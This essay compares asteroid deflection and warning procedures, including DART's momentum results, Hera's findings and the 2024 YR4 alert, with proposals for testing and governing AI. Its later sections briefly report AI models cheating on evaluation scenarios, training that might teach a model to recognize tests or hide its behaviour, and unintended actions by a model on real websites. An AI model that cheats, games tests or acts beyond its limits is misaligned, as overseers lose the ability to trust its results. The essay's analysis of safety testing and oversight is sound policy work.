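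An asteroid hits Earth only if both reach the same point in space at the same time. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives ten minutes late will usually miss. Engineers therefore try to change when an asteroid arrives, most efficiently by pushing it forwards or backwards along its path.

Suppose they push it forwards by 1 cm per second. An asteroid on an orbit like Earth's travels at about 30 km per second, so the push adds one part in 3 million to its speed. The extra speed carries it onto a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. By Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to the time it takes, that time grows by three times the fractional change in speed. Here that is one part in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. After ten years the asteroid is running 316 seconds late, which at 30 km per second puts it about 9,500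 km behind where it would have been, roughly one and a half times Earth's radius. The general rule is

shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t

where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time between the push and the expected impact.

Earth's gravity pulls a passing asteroid inwards, so a shift of one Earth radius is not quite enough to make it miss. To miss, an asteroid that would otherwise strike at 17 km per second, as 2024 YR4 would have, must be on a path that would pass at least about 8,500 km from Earth's centre if gravity didn't bend it. A shift of 9,500 km is just enough, even for an asteroid heading for the centre.

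The rule is only approximate. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give the push needed to move the arrival point by one Earth radius as 3.5 cm per second divided by the number of years available. By that formula, 1 cm per second applied ten years early moves the arrival point almost three Earth radii, about twice as far as in the example. Much of the difference probably comes from the shape of the orbit. The factor of 3 holds for a circular orbit, but many asteroids follow elongated ones, and a push at the point nearest the Sun, where they move fastest, changes the arrival time more. Under either formula, halving the warning time doubles the push needed.

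### Hitting Dimorphos

The push from a collision depends on four quantities:

Δv = β × m × U / M

Here m is the mass of the spacecraft, U is the speed of the collision, M is the mass of the asteroid and β is the momentum enhancement factor, which is 1 if the debris adds no push. Before DART, simulations and laboratory experiments had given values of β from about 1 to 6, as Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023) report in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*. The same spacecraft could therefore have moved an asteroid about six times as far under the highest estimate as under the lowest.

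A change of a few millimetres per second is very hard to detect in an asteroid that circles the Sun at 30 km per second, so DART's planners chose a pair of asteroids. Dimorphos, which is about 151 m wide, circled the larger Didymos at only about 17 cm per second, so the same change was a noticeable fraction of its speed. From Earth the two look like a single point of light, which dims whenever one passes into the other's shadow. By timing the dips, astronomers knew before the impact that Dimorphos completed an orbit every 11 hours and 55 minutes, to within about half a second. The pair was also fairly easy for a spacecraft to reach, Dimorphos was about the size of an asteroid that a kinetic impactor might one day have to move, and neither asteroid threatened Earth.

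DART launched in November 2021 and cost about $325 million, a fifth of the price of NEO Surveyor. *Successful kinetic impact into an asteroid for planetary defence* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) reports that the spacecraft steered itself for the final four hours, aiming at Didymos until its camera could make out Dimorphos, 73 minutes before the collision. At impact it weighed 579 kg and was closing at 6.14 km per second. It hit within 25 m of the centre of an asteroid whose shape nobody had seen until that day. Daly's team concluded that a mission against an asteroid less than 1 km wide could succeed without sending a scout first.

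NASA had required the mission to change Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds, according to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025). Engineers expected a change of about 7 minutes if the debris added no momentum. In *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found that the period had fallen by 33 minutes, give or take one, which is 27 times the threshold. They got the same answer from the dips in brightness alone and with radar and DART's pictures added.

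The rule for orbits round the Sun also converts this result into a change in speed. Dimorphos's orbital period fell by 4.6%, so its speed changed by about a third as much, 1.5%, or 2.7 mm per second. Cheng and colleagues, who accounted for the two asteroids' shapes, got 2.70 ± 0.10 mm per second.

To get β from this, they needed the mass of Dimorphos, which DART could not measure. If Dimorphos is as dense as the pair as a whole, at 2,400 kg per cubic metre, its mass is about 4.3 billion kg. The spacecraft's own momentum, 579 kg × 6,145 m per second, then accounts for only 0.83 mm per second. Cheng and colleagues calculated a β of 3.6 for that density, which makes the total change in velocity 3.0 mm per second. This is a little more than the measured 2.7 because the push did not point exactly along the orbit. A lighter Dimorphos would have needed less push from the debris, so β could be as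 low as 2.2 at a density of 1,500 or as high as 4.9 at 3,300. The measurement of the orbit was accurate to about 3%, but β, which engineers most wanted for planning other missions, was uncertain by a factor of two.

### New measurements, and Hera's arrival

Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, estimated β without knowing the asteroid's mass. They simulated the debris cloud and adjusted the sizes, speeds and directions of its particles until the simulated images matched real ones taken by LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that flew past within minutes of the impact, and by the Hubble Space Telescope over the following weeks. Adding up the particles' momentum gave a β of 2.13 ± 0.19. From this β and the measured deflection, they calculated a density of about 1,435 kg per cubic metre, and so a mass of about 2.6 billion kg.

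With those values the formula gives a push of 2.9 mm per second, almost the same as before, because the asteroid's lower mass offsets the weaker recoil. But the new density is slightly below the lowest that Cheng's team had considered. If Dimorphos is made of the same kind of rock as the meteorites it most resembles, about 60% of it would have to be empty space, twice what Daly's team had suggested.

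In one typical simulation by Song and colleagues, debris that left faster than 1 m per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push from recoil. Particles less than 3 cm in radius accounted for nearly all the visible brightness but only 59% of the extra push, so a plume's brightness is a poor guide to how far an asteroid has moved. *Morphology of ejecta features from the impact on asteroid Dimorphos* collects estimates of the total ejected mass that run from about 6,500 to 52,000 tonnes, the lowest of which is more than 10,000 times the mass of the spacecraft.

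In March 2026 NASA announced that the impact had also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by a fraction of a second, the first time a human-made object had measurably altered a celestial body's solar orbit. In *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*, Rahil Makadia of the University of Illinois, the study's first author, put the change in speed at 11.7 micrometres per second. By the rule above, that moves the pair about 11 km in ten years. The measurement is useful as a check on β. It implies a value of 2.0 ± 0.3 for the pair as a whole, and Song's reconstruction gives 2.04.

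The European Space Agency (ESA) launched Hera in October 2024 to study the effects of the collision. It reached the two asteroids in November 2026 and began surveying them from 25 to 30 km away, according to ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids*. Before it arrived, scientists disagreed about whether DART had dug a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or left it much as it was. Patrick Michel, Hera's principal investigator, told BBC Sky at Night Magazine, in *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026), that all three were true. The side that DART hit is now a flattened crater the size of a sports stadium, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022.

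Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos but now tumbles, and hundreds of previously unseen boulders orbit the pair. According to *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026), Hera should move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027. Hera's most important measurement for planetary defense will be the mass of Dimorphos, which should show whether β was nearer to 2.1 or 3.6.

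### What one collision leaves untested

DART's push would not have saved Earth from an asteroid like Dimorphos orbiting the Sun alone, unless it came very early. Changing the asteroid's speed by 2.7 mm per second moves its arrival point by about 2,600 km in ten years. Moving it by one Earth radius takes 25 years, or 13 years on Byers and Boley's version of the rule. A real mission would need a heavier spacecraft, a faster one, or several.

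Larger asteroids are much harder to move because mass grows with the cube of the width. An asteroid 1 km across, the size Spaceguard set out to find, has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density. Changing its speed by 1 cm per second would take about a thousand DARTs. For objects of that size, planners mostly think of nuclear explosives. A device would explode a short distance from the surface and vaporize a layer of it, and the vapour would push the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket. Nobody has tried this on an asteroid, but Byers and Boley cite a 2007 report to Congress in which NASA judged it 10 to 100 times as effective as the alternatives it analyzed.

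A spacecraft may well be powerful enough to deflect a small asteroid, but the time is short. Suppose 2024 YR4 had been heading for the middle of Earth in December 2032, and a spacecraft like DART had hit it on its return in December 2028. If the asteroid had a mass of 210,000 tonnes and β was 1, it would have shifted by about 6,400 km, less than the 8,500 km needed to miss. If β was 2, it would have shifted by 12,800 km and missed. Engineers would have had less than four years to prepare and launch the spacecraft, without knowing which value of β was right. Daly and colleagues say that at least several years of warning are needed, and preferably decades.

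The debris may also have added more to the push at Dimorphos than it would at other asteroids. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) notes that the high β may reflect the properties of this asteroid, since gravity and strength both affect how much material escapes. Byers and Boley point out that β could fall below 1 if shock waves threw material off the far side.

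Byers and Boley also warn that a single hard push could break an asteroid up, and that the pieces could then explode over several places. A rubble pile that lost a whole side when a 579 kg spacecraft hit it might not survive a much heavier one. They suggest that several smaller impacts would be safer. Given Hera's observations, planners should expect the second spacecraft to meet a tumbling target with boulders around it.

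A "gravity tractor" would avoid these problems because its effect doesn't depend on the asteroid's structure. The spacecraft would hover beside the asteroid for years and pull it along with its own slight gravity. The method is untested, and changing the speed of something like Dimorphos by 1 mm per second would take well over 100 kg of fuel, even with efficient engines.

### Whether to build a deflector before finding a threat

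In 1994 Sagan and Ostro argued that governments should search for asteroids but not develop ways to deflect them until a search found one on course to hit Earth. They put the chance of finding such an object in the 21st century at 1 in 5,000, and expected a survey to give decades of warning. Waiting would therefore add almost no risk, and later technology would probably be cheaper and safer. In the meantime, a country with a working deflector could use it to steer a harmless asteroid into Earth.

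Sagan and Ostro tried to estimate how easy it would be to steer an asteroid into Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around 1 km wide that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one of those in a century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it. The best candidate was 1991 OA, which about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives could steer into Earth in 2070. But once a survey had listed nearly all of the estimated 2,000 asteroids of this kind, finding a suitable one might take only a few years. The search that Sagan and Ostro supported would therefore make misuse easier, which is partly why they worried so much about the deflector. When people objected that only a madman would do such a thing, they replied that madmen had governed modern states, citing Hitler's 1945 order to destroy Germany.

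The argument against keeping deflectors ready is stronger than it first looks, because a deflector built in advance helps only if an asteroid is found too late for anyone to build one. The chance that one of the large asteroids still to be found will hit Earth is only about 1 in 100,000 per century. To be worth keeping, a standing force of nuclear deflectors would have to be less likely than that to cause a similar disaster, and I doubt any government could promise that.

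The main reply is that hitting Earth is much harder than missing it. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, argues that a defender can send an asteroid almost anywhere, while an attacker has to hit one small planet. DART supports this. If a defender expects a β of 2 and gets 4, the asteroid misses Earth by more than planned. An attacker who has to move an asteroid 500,000 km and misjudges the push by 5% is off by 25,000 km and misses Earth. But Sagan and Ostro had in mind a series of small nuclear explosions, with someone tracking the asteroid after each one, which would let an attacker correct mistakes. A series of explosions would also give other countries more time to notice, if they were watching.

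Founders Pledge adds that an asteroid is a bad weapon even for someone who can aim it. It takes months or years to arrive, everyone can see it coming, it works only once, and the victim may be able to deflect it. These are good reasons for an army to choose something else, but they matter less to a ruler or cult that wants to kill everybody, the case Sagan and Ostro feared most. Founders Pledge argues that such people would find engineered diseases far cheaper. That seems right for now, though the group concedes that the danger could grow if people settle other planets and move asteroids routinely.

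The philosopher Joel Marks objects from the opposite side, arguing in *The Worst Case* (Marks 2022) that waiting leaves people defenceless against the largest objects. Telescopes would not see a comet 10 km wide until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and it could then reach Earth in less than a year, far sooner than anyone could build a mission from scratch. He therefore wants nuclear explosives ready to launch, or already in space. Toby Ord thinks no proposed method would work on an object that large, but Marks cites a calculation that one would, if countries had prepared. Marks also expects that any deflector strong enough could be misused, so he sees little point in waiting for a safer one.

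Marks is right that Sagan and Ostro's decades of warning do not apply to new comets, as Sagan and Ostro admitted. But an impact large enough to cause extinction has about a one in a million chance of happening in a given century. If the threat of extinction makes that small chance worth worrying about, the possibility that deflectors lead to a nuclear war deserves the same attention.

NASA tested asteroid deflection without waiting for a threat, but its method, hitting the asteroid with a fast spacecraft, is of little use to an attacker. Sagan and Ostro had mentioned such collisions only in passing, among methods they considered too weak or too far off to discuss. Nuclear deflection, which worried them, remains undeveloped, and governments have still not settled who would decide to use it.

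### What would count as such a test for AI

A remedy for AI risk would be a method that stops a very capable system from deceiving or overriding the people responsible for it. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI models pursue what people intend, have many candidates, and some could be tested today in a way a little like DART. For example, a developer could take a model that cheats in about half its runs on Gray Swan's scenarios, as Grok 4.7 did in 2026, and announce what reduction would count as success. The developer would then apply a new training method and let Gray Swan repeat the measurement.

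If the rate fell to 1%, the result would share several of DART's strengths. The developer would have set the threshold in advance, the target would be fairly safe, and outsiders would have measured the outcome. The test would also cost far less than $325 million, and researchers could repeat it on another model the following week, whereas NASA has hit only one asteroid this way. Cheating rates differ so much between current models that something developers do probably already has a large effect, though the figures do not show what it is.

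A 1% cheating rate would be hard to interpret. NASA wanted to change the orbit of Dimorphos, and telescopes measured that orbit. A model's cheating rate in 25 scenarios is only a clue to what people want to know, which is how the model would act with real power and nobody checking. Training could lower the rate by making the model honest or by making it better at recognizing a test, and the score might be the same in both cases.

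Engineers can also extend DART's result to other asteroids because they know the form of the equation. Momentum is conserved for an asteroid of any size, and most of the uncertainty about a collision is in the value of β. A cautious planner can assume a β of 1, or a little less, and send a spacecraft big enough to deflect the asteroid even then. Alignment researchers have no equation of this kind, so they can't plan for the worst case by using more of the same remedy. A training method that works on this year's model might do nothing for next year's, or might teach it to hide what it is doing.

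More tests would help with that, as they would for asteroids, but testing on AI has a limit that testing on asteroids doesn't. Dimorphos had roughly the size and mass of an asteroid that could destroy a city, but its orbit made it harmless, so NASA could test the remedy at full scale without danger. Current AI models are safe to experiment on mostly because their abilities are limited. A model capable enough for a full-scale test of the remedy may also be capable enough to do serious harm if the remedy fails.

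Researchers can try to make a capable model harmless by isolating it. Its safety would then depend on where it is, as Dimorphos's did. But the isolation has to hold, and Claude's unintended actions on real websites, some of them during Anthropic's evaluations, are a warning about relying on it with stronger models. NASA did not have this worry because DART could not have pushed Didymos into Earth.

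The best available substitute for a physical law may be a record of successful predictions. Before a company trains its next model, researchers could publish how well they expect a given remedy to work on it, and outsiders could then check the prediction. Companies release new models so often that such a record could build up within a year or two. Several correct predictions in a row would be evidence that the remedy carries over from one model to the next, and even one badly wrong prediction would be a useful warning. The record would be least reliable when a model first becomes able to outwit its testers, because no earlier model could have done so.

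Sagan and Ostro gave two reasons to wait. The first was that a remedy could itself be dangerous, and this is partly true of AI. A method that makes a powerful system obey its owner would also make it obey a bad owner, and it would help companies sell more capable systems sooner. The second was that waiting carried little risk, because the hazard was rare and people would see it coming decades ahead. This applies less well to AI, which is improving so fast, by METR's measurements, that researchers who wait for a clear threat may have very little time left to test anything.

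Astronomers could look for dangerous asteroids first and develop a remedy later, whereas AI companies are building the possible hazard while the remedy is still unproven. The companies could, however, hold a system back until a remedy had passed a test that outsiders accept.

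## What the comparison implies for organizing action on AI

Astronomers have an agreed procedure for warning governments about a dangerous asteroid, and in January 2025 they used it on a real one for the first time. The news spread quickly and accurately, but the procedure would have helped much less if somebody had needed to launch a rocket.

### The asteroid warning chain

NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office runs the American part of planetary defense. A 2017 NASA directive requires it to tell the agency's leaders and other departments when an asteroid's impact probability passes a set level. Two groups formed in 2014 handle the international part. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories with the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, advises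 on what spacecraft could do about a threat. Its members include 20 space agencies, according to *Near Earth Asteroids* by Romana Kofler of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. Her office passes IAWN's warnings on to the UN's member states.

The thresholds come from IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), a three-page paper for a UN committee:

| Step | Impact probability | Width of object | Time until impact |
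|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | no limit |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |
| Governments prepare on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |

The two groups chose 1% because it is a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late, and because officials and the public can understand it. The 20 m limit is based on Chelyabinsk, where an object about 18 m across did a surprising amount of damage. Starting to plan decades ahead leaves time to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid first, and perhaps to leave a radio beacon on it.

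The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1% on January 27, 2025, a week after a new president took office. On the evening of January 28, according to Borzych, Kelly Fast, the acting head of NASA's coordination office, emailed NASA's leaders, the White House science office, FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department. She wrote, "This is not an exercise." The next evening she notified SMPAG and the UN, and on January 30 the UN office told the member states. The notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), described a corridor of possible impact points from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. IAWN added that by April the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent, but would more likely fall below 1% again.

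Under the agreed thresholds, SMPAG should probably have started planning missions, since the asteroid was likely to be more than 50 m wide and the possible impact was less than eight years away. On February 5 it decided that this was premature and that it would look again in late April or early May, when astronomers would have nearly all the data they were going to get. Borzych explains that the thresholds are non-binding guidance. Waiting was sensible, since the probability of impact fell below 1% fifteen days later, but it would have left less time to prepare a mission if the threat had persisted. A NASA study found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid, and waiting until May would have used up three of the ten months available to prepare it. Brent Barbee, who led the study, thought that such a short schedule was beyond current technology anyway.

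Specialists rehearse responses to invented asteroids at the Planetary Defense Conference, which next meets in Montreal in May 2027. In the *Planetary Defense Conference Exercise 2017*, participants who faced a 1% chance of impact recommended a warning and a study of possible missions, but no real preparations. In 2025 SMPAG did less than those participants had recommended, although individual engineers studied the options informally. Japan's space agency looked at whether Hayabusa2, a spacecraft already in flight, could hit 2024 YR4. Borzych recommends making the rehearsals more realistic, because planning in them has usually started at level 1 on the Torino scale, a level that asteroids now reach two or three times a year.

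The response was weakest at the start, when astronomers had to be alerted. The three operators of the Goldstone radar in California would have needed a text message by December 28, the day after 2024 YR4 was discovered, but all were away for the holidays. Some astronomers who study what asteroids are made of learned about the asteroid only after it had become too faint for one of their main telescopes. In April 2025 NASA and its partners tested earlier alerts and a shared chat channel on another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which briefly reached level 1.

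The chain also depended on very few people. In January, wildfires near Los Angeles closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced most of its orbit analysts to evacuate. Davide Farnocchia kept the calculations going from Idaho. New telescopes should find about ten times as many objects as current ones. Experts told Borzych to expect between several level 1 ratings a year and one a month, which is a lot of work for a small office.

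### Where the chain stops

No one is required to act on an IAWN warning beyond passing it on. In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) write that in 2025 the public saw the activation of "a plan to make a plan". They point out that countries can ignore the recommendations of both IAWN and SMPAG, and that no country has a clear mandate to act. SMPAG itself has noted that none seems willing to take on the responsibility.

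The law even gives countries a reason not to deflect an asteroid. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless, but it owes nothing if it does not act. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid heading for northern South America just far enough to hit West Africa, the launching country might face an enormous bill, although Kendal and colleagues think it unclear whether the convention covers damage by an asteroid that a spacecraft has moved. They suggest that countries could adopt a mission plan jointly and share the liability, but concede that current law probably does not work that way.

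Nuclear deflection raises harder legal questions. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in space also forbids nuclear deflection if read literally. Kendal and colleagues think another reading may be possible, because the treaty's purpose is to keep radioactivity out of the human environment and a deflection would happen far from Earth. SMPAG's legal group counts nuclear deflection devices as nuclear weapons, which the Outer Space Treaty bans from orbit. The UN Security Council could approve a one-time exception in an emergency, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

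In practice, as Kendal and colleagues expect, a threatened country with its own rockets would probably act alone. India lay under 2024 YR4's possible impact corridor and could have tried, but most other countries there could not. They may also be able to turn to China, which is planning its own asteroid warning network, including spacecraft to look for asteroids coming from the Sun's direction, according to journalist Andrew Jones's *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* (2026).

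### Who reports what about AI

Several partial arrangements for AI appeared in the autumn of 2026. None of those already in place requires anyone to act on a warning or has a numerical threshold like IAWN's.

| Arrangement | Who reports | To whom | What prompts a report | Who must then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN's asteroid warnings | IAWN | SMPAG and UN member states | 1% chance of impact, object over 10 m | Nobody |
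| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Six METR staff | Anthropic and the public | Their own findings | Nobody; Anthropic decides |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Four organizations | OpenAI and the public | Findings within an agreed scope | Nobody; OpenAI decides |
| US–China channel | Either government | The other government | An AI incident | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Countries and companies that signed | One another | A serious incident | Nobody |
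| UN framework | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies and outside testers | The government | Risky training, or a much stronger model | The company, which must wait or stop if the government blocks it |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for a government that can close the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds and leave any response to the company and public opinion. The same is true of the four organizations working inside OpenAI under the agreements it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

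Evaluators had already learned a good deal from this kind of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public text to reflect METR's comments. Companies have good reason to welcome findings like these. But a finding that a model was too dangerous to use would cost a company a great deal of money, and no outside evaluator could make the company act on it.

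The channel between the United States and China came out of a summit in September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But unless the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, each will decide for itself what to report. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), when the presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

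Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert might not reach some of the people who most need it.

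Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Judging by the asteroid groups, a year is very little time. The General Assembly welcomed the plan for those groups in December 2013, and they did not agree on their thresholds until early 2017, although no government or company stood to lose from the agreement.

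Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is the only proposal in the table that would force anyone to stop. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The time horizon that METR measures doubles about every 110 days, so the wait would be shorter than one doubling. It would probably be long enough for a round of tests, but not for fixing a serious problem they revealed.

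Two existing laws go further than the voluntary arrangements. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

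### Whether quiet persuasion is enough

No industry had a reason to oppose planetary defense, and searching for asteroids was cheap. AI has a rich industry behind it and its risk is disputed, so one might conclude that experts who quietly brief officials will not achieve much.

David Morrison's quiet briefings of congressional staff helped bring about a study, but money for the asteroid search came slowly and mostly when it suited other plans. Nobody objected to that search, so briefings are likely to achieve even less on AI, where companies do object.

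On the other hand, experts built the warning chain without a public campaign. A UN working group recommended it, governments approved it, and specialists chose the numbers. In late 2026 US officials responded within days to private warnings about weaknesses in codes. Both requests took few resources to meet and went to people already responsible for the problem.

AI specialists could make similar progress on questions that companies have few objections to, such as what counts as a serious incident and how soon to report it. Giving governments the power to block training would be harder, because legislators would have to vote against wealthy companies, and few will do so unless voters want it. An article in UnHerd argues that AI's risks are harder to grasp than an oncoming asteroid because AI is a social phenomenon as well as a technical one. This makes a public campaign more difficult, but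 it is still necessary.

### Whether AI's advantages make up for the difference

The contrast with asteroids may also be too pessimistic about action on AI, which has some political advantages that asteroids never had. One is that the estimated risk is much higher. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a chance of at least 17% that one of them kills 5 billion people or more in the next century. For an American alive today, that means about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

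The same method gives about 0.6% per decade for AI alone. That is some 800 times the 1993 estimate of the risk from impacts, which was 1 in 20,000 over a lifetime, or about 1 in 140,000 per decade. A sceptic who rejects Ord's 10% and uses the superforecasters' estimate instead, about 1 in 2,000 per decade if spread evenly, still gets a risk from AI roughly 70 times that from impacts.

Shulman and Thornley add that such figures need not be accurate to justify action, since it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. This is a good argument for officials who already trust the estimates. But astronomers had a similar argument and better estimates, and the argument had little effect on their budget.

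People also use AI every day, and they tend to fear technological hazards more than natural ones. So far this has helped organizers unevenly. The November votes against data centers were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, and officials can respond to those voters by regulating data centers but not AI models. Daily use also shows people what AI is good for, while asteroids have no everyday uses.

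AI reached top-level politics faster than asteroids did. Seventeen years passed between the Snowmass workshop of 1981 and NASA's promise in 1998 to find 90% of the large asteroids. The American and Chinese presidents were discussing guardrails for AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. The optimists are right that AI can get political attention, which was the hardest thing for astronomers to get. They have less evidence that attention leads to mobilization, since almost everything that attention to AI has produced so far is voluntary.

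Another, less often mentioned advantage in organizing action on AI is that governments know who builds the most capable models and where those companies are. An inspector can visit them, and a court can order them to stop. With an asteroid, governments can only deflect it or evacuate the area it would hit.

### What a small programme can say about a large one

Even with everything in its favour, the asteroid programme was slow and cheap, so it may be a poor guide to the scale of effort that AI would need. One percent of US output is more than 2,000 times NASA's 2023 planetary defense budget, and the average share recommended for AI risk in Charles Jones's model is far higher. No government has ever spent that much on a catastrophe that nobody had lived through, and the history of Spaceguard cannot show how one would come to do so.

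Delay was nearly harmless for asteroids. If a global catastrophe happens once every 500,000 years on average, the seventeen years between Snowmass and NASA's promise carried a risk of about 1 in 29,000. If AI risk is again spread evenly over time, the risk over seventeen years is about 1 in 1,200 using the superforecasters' estimate and about 1 in 150 using the AI experts' 3%. Congress could lose interest in asteroids for a few years at a time with little danger. If the experts are anywhere near right, a government that treats AI the same way will be taking a much larger risk, even before allowing for how fast the models improve.

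The asteroid programme is still of some use as a guide to cost. Some of what AI needs, such as reporting rules and testing, costs little by government standards, and the programme shows how such modest measures get started, but also that they can stall. The search for asteroids of 140 m or more is years past its deadline, and ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) reports that scientists were still asking for more telescopes.

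### What could be copied

A law could set a numerical goal for AI, as it did for asteroids, as long as the goal is countable. For example, it could require that by a certain date outside evaluators test every model above a given size before its maker uses it internally. Congress could then see each year how far short the effort had fallen, as it could with the asteroid survey. A goal of finding 90% of dangerous behaviors would not work, because nobody knows the total. The size limit would need regular revision because companies, unlike asteroids, can respond to it by training models that stay just below it.

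A standing office is easier to copy. When 2024 YR4 crossed the threshold, new officials who had been in their jobs for a week did not know the notification rules, but NASA's coordination office did, and it had a list of people to call. The Institute of International Relations Prague wants to go further and turn IAWN into a properly funded public institution, because asteroids will remain a threat for generations. For AI, an office with a budget and legal duties would be more durable than a task force that a president can announce and soon abandon.

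Thresholds are worth agreeing on early, before anyone knows whom they will affect. When the asteroid thresholds were set in 2017, nobody knew which country would lie under the first impact corridor, so no government had a reason to push them up or down. With AI, everyone already knows which companies would reach a threshold first. Companies set many of the current AI thresholds themselves, and a company can drop its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promises to pause on its own if necessary. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used aviation as a model in its report on AI risk thresholds. Aviation has many past accidents from which to calculate risk, which AI lacks, but it also has regulators who can ground a plane.

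AI models would also reach a threshold much sooner than asteroids did. IAWN's 1% rule was almost eight years old when an asteroid first met it. Suppose lawmakers required outside testing before a company used any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. Public models had reached 27 hours in November 2026, and at METR's measured pace they would pass 100 about seven months later. Lawmakers would have to set several levels at once and decide in advance what happens at each.

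Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) also tried to adapt the Torino scale. Their paper, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, proposed six colours, from white to purple, and rated AI red and asteroids green. When the probability is unknown, the colour depends on how much prevention the risk calls for. They argue that this often works because the right action hardly changes with the probability. That is true of cheap measures, but not of a halt to AI development, which may be worth its cost on one group's estimate of the probability and not on another's.

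The physicist Tommaso Dorigo, writing for Science 2.0, proposed an AI version of the Torino scale that runs from 0 to 10. Any threat to humanity's existence scores at least 9, however unlikely. Dorigo admits that the values are arbitrary and can't guide decisions, and hopes only that they will start a useful discussion. The original scale is useful because an asteroid's rating changes as astronomers learn more about it. The asteroid 2024 YR4 went from 1 to 3 and back to 0 in under two months, while a hostile superintelligence would stay at 9 or 10 no matter what anyone discovered.

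Other features of planetary defense work only because an asteroid does not react. Observers could publish their measurements of 2024 YR4 without making an impact more likely. A published account of how a model gets around its safeguards may help people who want to misuse it, or end up in the next model's training data. Some secrecy about AI is therefore reasonable, but it also gives companies an excuse to hide findings that merely embarrass them. A fair compromise is for an evaluator to read the full report and say publicly whether the omitted parts matter, as METR did in its pilot.

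SMPAG could also wait after a threshold was crossed, because the asteroid was years away and the next observations were certain to make the danger clearer. A company that keeps using an AI model while it waits for better evidence is still exposed to whatever the model does, and later tests may be no clearer. Crossing an AI threshold should therefore put the model on hold until somebody gives a reason to release it.

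The hardest feature of planetary defense to copy is that one country can do most of the work. The United States paid for most of the asteroid search and flew DART without needing anyone's agreement, and a successful deflection would protect people everywhere, so a voluntary network and one willing government may be enough. But careful AI companies in one country do not protect anyone from a careless company in another, so the countries that did not sign the Paris Call matter at least as much as those that did.
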